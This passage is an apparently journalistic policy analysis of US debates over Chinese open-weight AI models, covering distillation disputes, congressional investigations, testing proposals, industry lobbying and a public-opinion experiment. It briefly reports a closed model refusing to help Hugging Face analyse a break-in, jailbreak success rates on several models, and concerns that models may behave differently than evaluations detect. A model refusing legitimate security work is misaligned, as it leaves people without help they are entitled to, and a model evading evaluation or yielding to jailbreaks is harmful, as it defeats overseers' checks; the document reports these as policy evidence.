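The signatories begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose software now supports most of the internet and is used throughout the American armed forces. They argue that the United States will lead in AI if its factories, hospitals and farms use the technology widely, whichever country has the best model. They say open weights help because a business can use cheap models for simple tasks, keep control of its data and change suppliers. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to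 trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot see. They ask the government to provide computing power, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

The letter does not mention China or name any other foreign country. This differs from the argument Meta had made since 2024, that Chinese models would fill the gap if American companies stopped publishing. That argument helps a company that wants to publish its own weights, but it is awkward for one that wants to keep using Kimi, because it treats the spread of Chinese models as a loss. DoorDash, which signed the letter, uses Kimi for some internal tasks. SpaceX, another signatory, bought the maker of Cursor, whose Composer 2 model is built on Kimi. A request to leave open models alone protects Chinese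 models as well as American ones without requiring any signatory to defend Beijing.

Although the letter's title is about American leadership, its signatories include France's Mistral, Germany's SAP and Siemens, Japan's Sakana AI, and Lenovo, a computer maker founded in Beijing. They presumably signed because they make, sell or use open models.

Just Security quotes an industry appeal for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", which is closer to a request for Chinese models. Those words do not appear in the text Microsoft published, so they may come from a separate letter.

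A recent case at Hugging Face supported the signatories' point about defenders. The company had turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that month after a closed model refused to help it analyse the break-in. The case is better evidence for the value of open models in general than for Chinese ones in particular. An American open-weight model of equal ability would have worked as well, as would a closed model whose developer let verified security teams past its safeguards. But Hugging Face needed help at once, and a ban in force that week would have removed the model it chose.

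### The line between openness and theft

That same week, the administration found a position that let it oppose Moonshot without opposing open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, called legitimate distillation, which makes smaller and more efficient models, vital to open innovation, but called "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology unacceptable. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that when Chinese firms committed theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table."

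The distinction depends on how a developer obtains a model's outputs. It is acceptable to buy access under an agreement and train a small model on the answers, but not to open thousands of accounts under false names or disguise where the requests come from. The open letter's signatories made almost the same distinction. They asked officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation, and they accepted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for misappropriation. Anthropic could also accept this distinction. The White House's complaint against China did not affect American users of Chinese models, at least until officials acted on it.

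A rule against improperly copying models easily passes the substitution test, because a French company can open false accounts too. But the bill that Representative Bill Huizenga drafted in April covers only China and Russia, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). It tells the government to identify organisations in those countries that improperly copied American models, and to consider blacklisting them or using emergency economic powers against them. It would not cover a company in Paris or Abu Dhabi that did the same. Leaving out the French company might be justified because American companies could expect a fair lawsuit in France, but that reason hardly applies to the Emirati company.

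The accusation that prompted the rule was also weaker than officials made it sound. They said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. Moonshot denied it, and the researcher Nathan Lambert judged that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, given the dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, and an 18-day shutdown soon followed, leaving Moonshot less than three weeks to query it before K3's launch. Moonshot may have distilled older Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February. That would still be misconduct, but it would not explain why K3 appeared to rival the newest American systems.

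Just Security objects to using national-security powers here. An American company that thinks a foreign competitor has stolen its trade secrets can go to the International Trade Commission, which hears both sides and can bar infringing products from the country. That would return the dispute to ordinary procedure and let Moonshot contest the evidence. But courts have not settled whether training on a model's answers infringes anything the commission protects, and an exclusion order is of limited use against a file that thousands of people already have.

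### Testing for the models that can be withdrawn

In August the White House adopted a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The administration did not plan to publish the text, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". An unnamed person familiar with the discussions said it relied on companies wanting Washington's goodwill, which China did not care about.

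The most formal result of the summer's alarm about Chinese open models was a review of closed models, most of them American. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded that the administration seemed less worried about Chinese competition than about a few closed laboratories dominating the market. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised President Biden's White House on AI, thought the arrangement might even help Chinese developers.

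The choice is hard to justify by danger alone. A developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but no review can help once an open model's weights are out. The framework is easier to understand as the part of AI policy that the government and the closed laboratories could agree on. CAISI can still test published Chinese weights without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late to prevent their release.

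### Restrictions on what governments use

Governments have acted much sooner to restrict the software they use themselves. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices within about three weeks of R1's release. The federal defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. These bans inconvenience few companies, and nobody disputes that an employer may decide what its staff install. The early state bans also rested on the strongest argument for restrictions, since an official who types into DeepSeek's app sends government business to China.

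The Pentagon also keeps a list of Chinese military companies, the 1260H list. After the Pentagon expanded it in June 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) advised defence contractors to make sure they bought no goods or services from listed companies. It is less clear how a rule about buying applies to a model that is free to download.

Civilian agencies have been less consistent. Reuters found in September 2026 that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations. The FBI had already accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology. The site may have done no harm, since proposed regulations are public, but the choice of model suggests that whoever built the site did not regard a Chinese model as a threat in itself.

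Congress could extend the restrictions through the defence bill for 2027. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) listed AI, Taiwan and supply chains among the main China provisions in both chambers' proposals. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). A provision in either text becomes law only if it survives negotiation between the chambers. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), a separate bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Companies would not be required to act on the warnings.

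### Naming the users

In November the administration was considering an even lighter measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed making American companies state on their websites that they used Chinese models. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support.

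The companies' replies show why disclosure might work. Airbnb stressed that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that American providers hosted the few Chinese ones. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, said it had substantially retrained the version of Qwen it uses and ran it entirely on its own systems. Both answers address real risks, but a website notice giving a model's country of origin wouldn't necessarily tell customers who hosts the model or what the company has changed. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which favours restrictions, calls such labels meaningless unless the government also publishes thorough evaluations.

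Two days after the Reuters report, on November 20, the House committees chaired by Garbarino and Moolenaar published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, received classified briefings and held closed meetings with agencies, companies and academics. The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
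- Companies choose them for cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes at the same price.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
- Beijing deliberately uses open release to make other countries dependent, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for what they gave away.
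- The risks grow as the models improve, and the models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect.

The finding about price is the least controversial and perhaps the most important, because it means companies have a sound commercial reason to use these models. The claim about extraction goes further than the public evidence, which shows a great deal of distillation but not how much of the models' ability came from it. The warning about undetected behaviour applies to every model, including American ones, and no test could refute it. Part of the chairmen's evidence is in a classified annex, so readers cannot check that part.

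The chairmen compare Chinese open models with drones from the Chinese company DJI. Police forces, farmers and power companies had adopted DJI's drones before Washington moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models in December 2025. The restriction covered foreign-made drones in general, although DJI had caused the alarm.

The Select Committee on the CCP announced the findings of its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) under a headline about China trying to get American companies "addicted", but the recommendations are calmer. Of the 12, Smalley mentions an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The report also covers sharing threat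 information, penalising illicit extraction and working with allies.

A ban confined to federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure would not affect Airbnb's customer service, so even the chairmen's proposal was much narrower than the general ban officials had discussed in July. The chairmen also asked the administration to give American developers of open models access to federal computers and to have agencies use their products. If the problem is that American companies have no affordable alternative, this recommendation is the most likely to help.

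### What could replace a ban

*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every highly capable model for its potential to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and for its tendency to escape human control. Only models that passed could enter the American market, wherever they came from. Testing would continue after release, and the authorities could withdraw a model if a new flaw appeared. CAISI might run the system through approved auditors, as it would under a proposed Great American AI Act. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers.

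One objection is that Chinese developers would refuse to take part. According to the essay, however, China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to submit models for approval before offering them to the public there, though mainly to control content. Testers also do not need a developer's cooperation to examine published weights. It is less clear what withdrawing an open model would mean, because the authorities could order Amazon or Databricks to stop hosting it, but copies on private servers would remain.

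The testers would also have to decide whether to remove a model's safeguards before testing it. If they test an open model as its developer released it, a model that behaves safely will pass even if its safeguards can be removed. If they remove the safeguards first, any sufficiently capable open model will probably fail, whether it is Chinese or American. A test that ignores a model's origin could therefore restrict open models generally, which neither the White House nor the letter's signatories want.

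*Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes testing and standards as a route to restrictions by origin. Its author, who also wrote CNAS's *Red Lines*, expects an immediate ban to fail because nobody can recall downloaded weights, and because allies and businesses would regard a ban without published evidence as arbitrary. He wants CAISI, with about $60 million a year, to test Chinese models regularly and publish the results. NIST would then write standards for all models, American or foreign. These would start as voluntary guidance and become binding through contracts, as NIST's rules on protecting sensitive government information did for defence contractors. He is confident that no Chinese model would currently come close to meeting them.

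The proposed testing is not fully neutral, because it would measure, among other things, "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". An American model that repeated Washington's views would almost certainly pass that test, and so would an Emirati model that flattered Abu Dhabi's rulers, since the UAE is not an adversary. This standard may be reasonable for a rival's models, but it assumes a rivalry that the tests cannot establish.

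One of the two precedents the essay offers for turning standards into law also did not depend on how well the product performed. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services and its software had deep access to customers' computers. Officials who followed this example could restrict Moonshot without testing anything. The comparison has the same weakness as the one with Huawei, because a self-hosted model receives no updates from its developer. The other precedent, a 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars, defines a category of product and excludes suppliers under those governments' jurisdiction. Test results could help decide which models and uses such a rule should cover.

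The essay itself raises another problem with restricting only sensitive uses, since a startup's code may later end up with a defence contractor. Taken seriously, this concern would justify extending the restrictions to almost all commercial software. A bill of materials could avoid the need for such broad restrictions, because the contractor could find out which model wrote the code and check the code before using it.

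### Why the same argument produced different results

The case against Chinese models became stronger between 2025 and late 2026. The models could carry out more of a cyberattack, more American companies relied on them, and three security agencies accused their developers of industrial-scale distillation. Restrictions on private companies did not follow, which suggests that evidence of danger was not the main influence on policy. The word "China" does not seem to have been enough either, since it had not led to such restrictions in 2025.

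Staff changes partly explain why support for a ban shifted. Axios' sources credit deregulators with stopping the first push for a ban, and the idea regained support after several of them left. But their departure did not lead to a ban, and Sacks could still argue against one from outside the government.

By 2026 industry had more to lose, because cloud companies hosted the models and startups had built products on them. More than 270 organisations signed a letter within days of the first reports of a ban. The administration's August framework then left released open models alone, as the signatories wanted. No public document shows that the letter caused this, and the administration had favoured open models since the Action Plan. But Reuters' sources said officials designed the disclosure plan to avoid angering industry.

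President Xi came to Washington for a state visit in September, and Trump met him again in Shenzhen on November 19, a day after Reuters revealed the disclosure plan. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, another Reuters story, published in the Jerusalem Post, notes Trump's warm tone. Garbarino and Moolenaar published their warning about dependence on China within hours of Trump's return.

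Diplomacy has the best evidence behind it because it explains why additions to the Entity List stopped even for companies unrelated to AI. It is also the influence that could change fastest. The committee approved DeepSeek's designation in 2025, and when Reuters reported on it in June 2026, the Commerce Department only needed to publish it.

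## Who uses the China argument, and what has it won them?

Fear of China did not produce a ban on Chinese open models, but people in Washington use it to ask for many other things, with mixed results. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Transformer about an open secret there: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." But some of the requests that relied most on China did badly, and some companies got what they wanted while hardly mentioning it.

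### Opposite requests from one premise

The companies disagree most clearly about chips. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales to China. He says China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. The controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which had a large Chinese business before the controls, calls them "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". David Sacks took Nvidia's side when he was the White House's AI adviser, arguing that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China has less reason to develop its own. All of them say they want to beat China, and which policy would better serve that aim depends on how fast Chinese chipmakers would improve with and without American competition.

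Meta used the China argument to defend open weights. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta said export controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard, "embedding authoritarian values in the global tech ecosystem". Platformer notes that Meta did not mention that Chinese military researchers had used Llama. Meta earns its money from advertising and gains when outside developers improve its free models. Cloud companies also benefit, because they charge for computing whichever model customers use. Clegg listed Amazon and Microsoft as hosts of Llama for government customers with sensitive data, and IBM as a supplier to national-security agencies.

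Venture investors mostly use the China argument to oppose regulation. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz helped pay for the campaign against SB 1047, has written that "the single greatest risk of AI" is Chinese dominance. His firm owns stakes in companies that would have to comply with new rules. In August 2025 it joined OpenAI's Greg Brockman in launching Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements on the same theme.

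Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund is worth more than $1.5 billion, according to the publication Transformer. He profits if governments and companies follow his advice, but someone who sincerely believed his forecast would probably make the same investments.

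Security think tanks and safety advocates have less to sell. The RAND Corporation and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology both took money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation that is Transformer's main funder. Many people in these circles believed that the first to build human-level AI might gain a lasting advantage. According to WIRED, several people from the Georgetown centre and the White House science office did the key work on the chip controls of October 2022. Those controls are probably the most important policy won with the China argument, and the people behind them stood to gain influence, grants and government jobs more than sales.

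Others use China to call for more open American models. Hedlin argues that China will control the field unless the government makes safer open-weight models a national priority. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the official definition of open-source AI, supports calls for more open models in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor, which would protect developers from liability if they meet set conditions. Any American company that publishes weights would welcome that protection, whether or not it competes with China.

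### OpenAI's fifteen pages

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. The fifteen-page response from OpenAI (2025) refers to China, its government or its Communist Party about 35 times. In its summary, OpenAI gave China as a reason for each of its five main requests, though the detailed section on government purchasing mentions only "geopolitical competition".

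OpenAI first asked for relief from state laws. It counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and proposed exempting companies that volunteered for federal testing from state rules on frontier models, such as SB 1047. It argued that a state can enforce its laws more easily against an American company than against a Chinese one, so these laws would give Chinese developers an advantage. The difference in enforcement is real, but OpenAI did not estimate how much the laws would slow it down. Chinese developers also face rules at home and need official approval before offering a chatbot to the public.

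The copyright request relied most on the China argument. OpenAI wanted the government to defend training on copyrighted works as fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Newspapers and authors were already suing OpenAI over such training. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use the material regardless of the law, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

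Without the fair-use defence, companies could still have bought licences, as OpenAI had already done from several publishers. OpenAI did not say how much this would cost or whether companies would lose their lead as a result. Japan's copyright law already allowed most training without permission, which lawfully gave Japanese companies a similar advantage, but OpenAI did not present Japan as a danger. Its commercial argument applies to any competitor with cheaper data, while its national-security claim also requires the competitor to be a rival state.

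On data centres, OpenAI warned that hundreds of billions of dollars of global investment would flow to projects "backed and shaped by the CCP" unless the United States moved quickly. It did not name any investor choosing between American and CCP-backed projects. It asked for tax credits, loans, government purchase commitments and faster permits, including a possible national-security waiver from environmental review. Two months earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres.

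OpenAI proposed export rules that would have kept powerful chips from China while removing limits on how much computing power friendly countries could buy. It called those countries the "Serviceable Addressable Market", a business term for the customers a company can realistically reach. It also wanted allies to ban Huawei chips.

OpenAI complained that security approval for selling to the federal government took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent. It suggested a faster route for companies that met certain criteria, which could include being incorporated in the United States and having their own ("first-party") model ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test. OpenAI would have qualified easily, but a startup offering a modified version of somebody else's open-weight model might not have, even if its product was secure and entirely American.

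OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" without giving evidence. DeepSeek's known backer was High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. OpenAI said DeepSeek's models more readily explained how to commit crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and blamed this on the Communist Party's attitude to American intellectual property. It cited a test by the network company Cisco, in which jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek R1 every time. But the Party's views cannot explain why jailbreaks in the same test also worked 96% of the time on Meta's largest Llama model and 86% of the time on OpenAI's own GPT-4o.

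### What two other companies asked for

Anthropic (2025) sent a ten-page submission that mentions China six times, in the sections on testing and export controls and in the conclusion. It wanted the government to be able to test powerful models, "foreign or domestic", and reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons. It also wanted exports of Nvidia's H20 chips to require licences, agreements with other countries to prevent smuggling, and a lower limit on how many chips some of those countries could order without review. The limit at the time was 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million.

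Anthropic's requests on energy and purchasing were as ambitious as OpenAI's. It called for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and for AI tools wherever federal employees handle text, images or sound. It did not use China to justify either request. On energy, it warned that "some authoritarian regimes" were trying to attract American companies with cheap power, and the articles it cited were about the Middle East.

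Hugging Face makes its money from a platform that hosts models from every country, so it would lose if governments divided the field by nationality. It argued in its *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025) that openness makes AI more efficient, more widely used and more secure. According to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face submits open source blueprint challenging big tech*, one of its examples was OlympicCoder, a small model that beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on difficult programming tasks. OlympicCoder supported the case for open development, but it was hardly evidence that American openness was beating China, because Hugging Face had built it from a version of Alibaba's Qwen and trained it on solutions written by DeepSeek R1.

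The Action Plan gave OpenAI and Anthropic much of what they wanted on data centres and government purchasing. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said many of the recommendations reflected the company's submission, and many also matched OpenAI's. Anthropic had asked for the data-centre and purchasing measures without invoking China, so they probably didn't depend on OpenAI's warnings. President Trump had made energy a priority on his first day in office, before either company sent its submission.

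The requests that relied most on China fared worse. The Action Plan did not mention copyright, although Trump repeated the argument when he launched it, saying that American companies couldn't pay for every article their models read when China did not. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation said the country needed it to beat China. The House passed the ban in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In September 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The administration required licences for the H20 chip in April 2025, as Anthropic wanted, but said in July that it would grant them. Nvidia had argued that selling to China would strengthen America's position.

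The argument's effect is also hard to separate from its users' access to government. Michael Kratsios came to the White House from Scale AI, which prepares AI training data and works for the Pentagon. Sriram Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Sam Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Officials who already agreed with these companies could cite China as the reason for decisions they would have made anyway.

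### What the argument brought in public money

The National Security Commission on AI is the best place to look for a link between the China argument and public spending. Congress created it in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." It wanted the Pentagon to raise its AI research spending about fivefold, to $8 billion a year by 2025, and federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026.

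Actual spending fell far short. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI budget request at about $800 million for 2021 and $1.8 billion for 2024, little more than a twofold rise, though the Pentagon and the commission may not have counted the same programmes. Congress must also approve a request before the Pentagon can spend the money. Civilian agencies were spending only about $3 billion a year on AI research by 2024.

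Even the increase that did occur may have had other causes. The Pentagon sent Congress its 2024 request in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and a year of drone warfare in Ukraine. Either event might have made officials want more AI, even without the China argument.

Defence contractors used the China argument. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will own it. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. After Trump's inauguration, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer reports these warnings alongside Scale's $249 million Pentagon deal and Palantir's contracts worth up to $10 billion.

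The contracts' dates and terms are not enough to show that the companies won them by warning about China. Scale won its deal in 2022, the year before Wang's testimony. Palantir's $10 billion is the most that the Army may spend over ten years under a 2025 agreement, which combined dozens of existing contracts. In December 2022, the Pentagon also awarded cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which had executives on the commission. But the Pentagon had been trying to buy a large cloud system since 2018, before the commission had published anything. The companies' warnings may still have helped in ways that left no record.

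The link is stronger for academic computing. In 2020 the commission recommended what became the National AI Research Resource, the programme that the Action Plan later sought to expand. In the defence act for 2021, Congress set up a task force to design it, and the National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024. The recommendation led to a programme but little new money, because the pilot relied heavily on existing agency budgets and computing time that companies donated.

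The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 involved much larger sums, including $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. Its supporters presented it as an answer to China, and companies that take the subsidies must agree not to expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. The China argument shaped the law, but a global chip shortage had also shut down American car factories in 2021, which gave Congress another reason to act. The subsidized factories can serve developers of both open and closed models.

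Public support for open American models has been much smaller. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, to build open models for scientific research. The foundation contributed $75 million, and Nvidia, which benefits when more people train and run models on its chips, contributed the rest. The foundation linked the grant to the Action Plan, which the White House had published three weeks earlier. But the foundation had selected the project through a research competition that must have begun long before then, so the plan can't explain why the institute won the grant.

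Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the Allen Institute, launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) campaign that same month. It presented China's lead in open models as a reason for the United States to fund its own. Lambert wanted an American laboratory with at least 10,000 advanced chips to train open models. At the price Anthropic gave for the H100, those chips alone would cost about $235 million, more than the entire grant. Lambert's employer stood to gain from the campaign because it was an obvious candidate for such funding, although his figures on Chinese models are among the most careful available. The grant came too soon after the launch for the campaign to have caused it.

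In 2026 the argument reached Congress in the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which a House subcommittee approved on September 1. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), its sponsor, introduced it as part of a race with "Communist China". Under the bill, the Commerce Department would help American open models by identifying what discourages their use, working with companies and drafting policies. It would also assess models from foreign adversaries, compare their cost and performance with those of American models, and publish the results. The bill could help American companies find customers, but Evans's announcement mentions no grants or computing power for training models.

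The bill covers models that "U.S. persons" develop and release, which leaves out Mistral's. It is less clear how the bill would treat an American model built on Qwen, which matters because so many large American open models are adapted from Chinese ones.

At a House hearing on technology in mid-2026, members of both parties warned about China, but Democrats said cuts to research funding would weaken the country, according to IANS's *US House advances push to counter China in tech race* (2026). In 2025, the administration had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. In the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the chairmen said they had examined whether American policy left companies choosing between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. If it does, the government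 could subsidize cheaper American models, but warnings about China have so far brought those models much more publicity than money.

### Lighter rules

Companies also use the China argument to oppose rules, and dropping rules costs the government nothing upfront. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief behind this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri does not deny that AI creates national-security problems, but he says deregulation would solve them only if three assumptions held.

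The first is that moving faster gives a country a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly for that, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures come from one measure, and a small difference in test scores can still matter in a cyberattack. But the British AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, which also suggests that a lead doesn't last long.

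The second assumption is that rules slow companies down a great deal. Abiri says well-designed rules can encourage innovation by reducing uncertainty, and relies partly on research that generally found environmental regulation had small effects on competitiveness. That research is only a rough guide to AI, where a few months can separate the best model from an outdated one. Still, people who say safety rules will give China the lead rarely estimate how much delay the rules would cause.

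The third assumption is that the extra speed makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks the opposite, because weaker oversight would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then biological weapons, and eventually leave people with AI systems they cannot control. His argument is strongest for risks from American developers. It is weaker for someone who downloads a dangerous Chinese model, since testing rules for OpenAI would not stop them. His argument therefore also requires other countries to adopt rules, or at least American rules to improve safety at home enough to be worth having alone.

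The title of his paper plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side could attack without destroying itself. If both countries drop their safeguards out of fear of each other, each faces more danger than if both had kept them. Samm Sacks saw a small example at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, where a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's opening words about a race for dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

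The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, writes in *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies first used competition with China to resist regulation and later also to seek public help with energy, land and infrastructure. OpenAI's submission fits this account well because it asked for both government loans and fewer state laws. The account shows who would benefit, but not how many rules would have passed without the China argument. Governor Newsom, for example, gave a different reason for vetoing SB 1047.

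Those who favour lighter rules answer that the competition is real. Representative Jay Obernolte told the 2026 hearing that the United States "cannot allow our adversaries, such as China, to overtake our position". China has said since 2017 that it wants to lead the world in AI, its army is interested in the technology, and its companies now make most of the best open models.

Transformer disputes a narrower claim, that the Chinese government is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and its economic planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. The Chinese developer Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. These facts are good evidence about Beijing's priorities, but the heads of DeepSeek,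 Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the government could change its plans if one of their companies gets close.

Even if both countries were racing towards AGI, a particular rule might still be worth the delay it caused. A test that delayed a release by two weeks would use up only a small part of a lead of several months, while a rule that delayed it by half a year could use up the whole lead. People who use the China argument against a rule therefore need to show how long the delay would be, and their critics need to show that the rule would prevent enough harm to justify it.

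### When the speaker profits

An argument can be true even if the company making it stands to gain. Nvidia would profit from selling chips to China even if it were right that the sales would help the United States, and Anthropic would benefit from chip controls even if they prevented a catastrophe. A company's interest is more useful for deciding what to check, because companies tend to leave out facts that could weaken their case. OpenAI left out the price of copyright licences, and Meta left out the Chinese army's use of Llama.

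Critics of the China argument have interests too. In *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused Evans of a double standard because his bill would promote American open models but publicize the risks only of adversaries' models. The newspaper wants to defend Chinese companies, and it calls China's approach open and inclusive without mentioning censorship. But it describes the bill correctly. The Commerce Department would not have to publish similar warnings about American models, although people can remove the safeguards from those models too.

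People who take a position that costs them money are more likely to believe it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control, which it said would cost it low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That suggests its leaders' fear of China is at least partly sincere, though the decision also made it harder for Chinese competitors to distil Claude. Amodei's statement that a model's country of origin does not matter for misuse also went against Anthropic's interest in a ban on Chinese models.

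OpenAI and Google signed the July 2026 open letter against premature restrictions on open models, even though such restrictions could have removed some of their cheapest competitors. Signing probably went against their interests less than this suggests. Both companies also publish some open-weight models, and OpenAI had a reason to respond to David Sacks's accusation against the closed laboratories.

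Sincere people can still be wrong about China. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One of the officials later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman may have believed his claim, but the intelligence agencies could investigate whether the project existed without first deciding whether he was sincere.

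## Does the framing change public opinion?

Polls regularly find that Americans want their country to lead in AI, but it takes a randomized survey experiment to show whether talk of a race made them want it. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in June 2018 for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, and it still seems to be the most direct test of the race argument on the American public.

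### An experiment with three texts

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in things like autonomous weapons and surveillance. A control group read nothing more. Everyone else read one of three additional texts:

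- The nationalist text said that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk text warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not understand, which could cause catastrophic accidents. It quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
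- The common-humanity text gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, or do the world good if people managed it properly.

Respondents then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that means losing some American advantages. The average scores below are calculated from the percentages in the report's appendix.

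| Text | People | Agree with more military AI | Disagree with more military AI | Average score on military AI | Agree with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 0.61 | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 0.54 | 45.9% |
| War risk | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 0.45 | 50.3% |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 0.60 | 51.2% |

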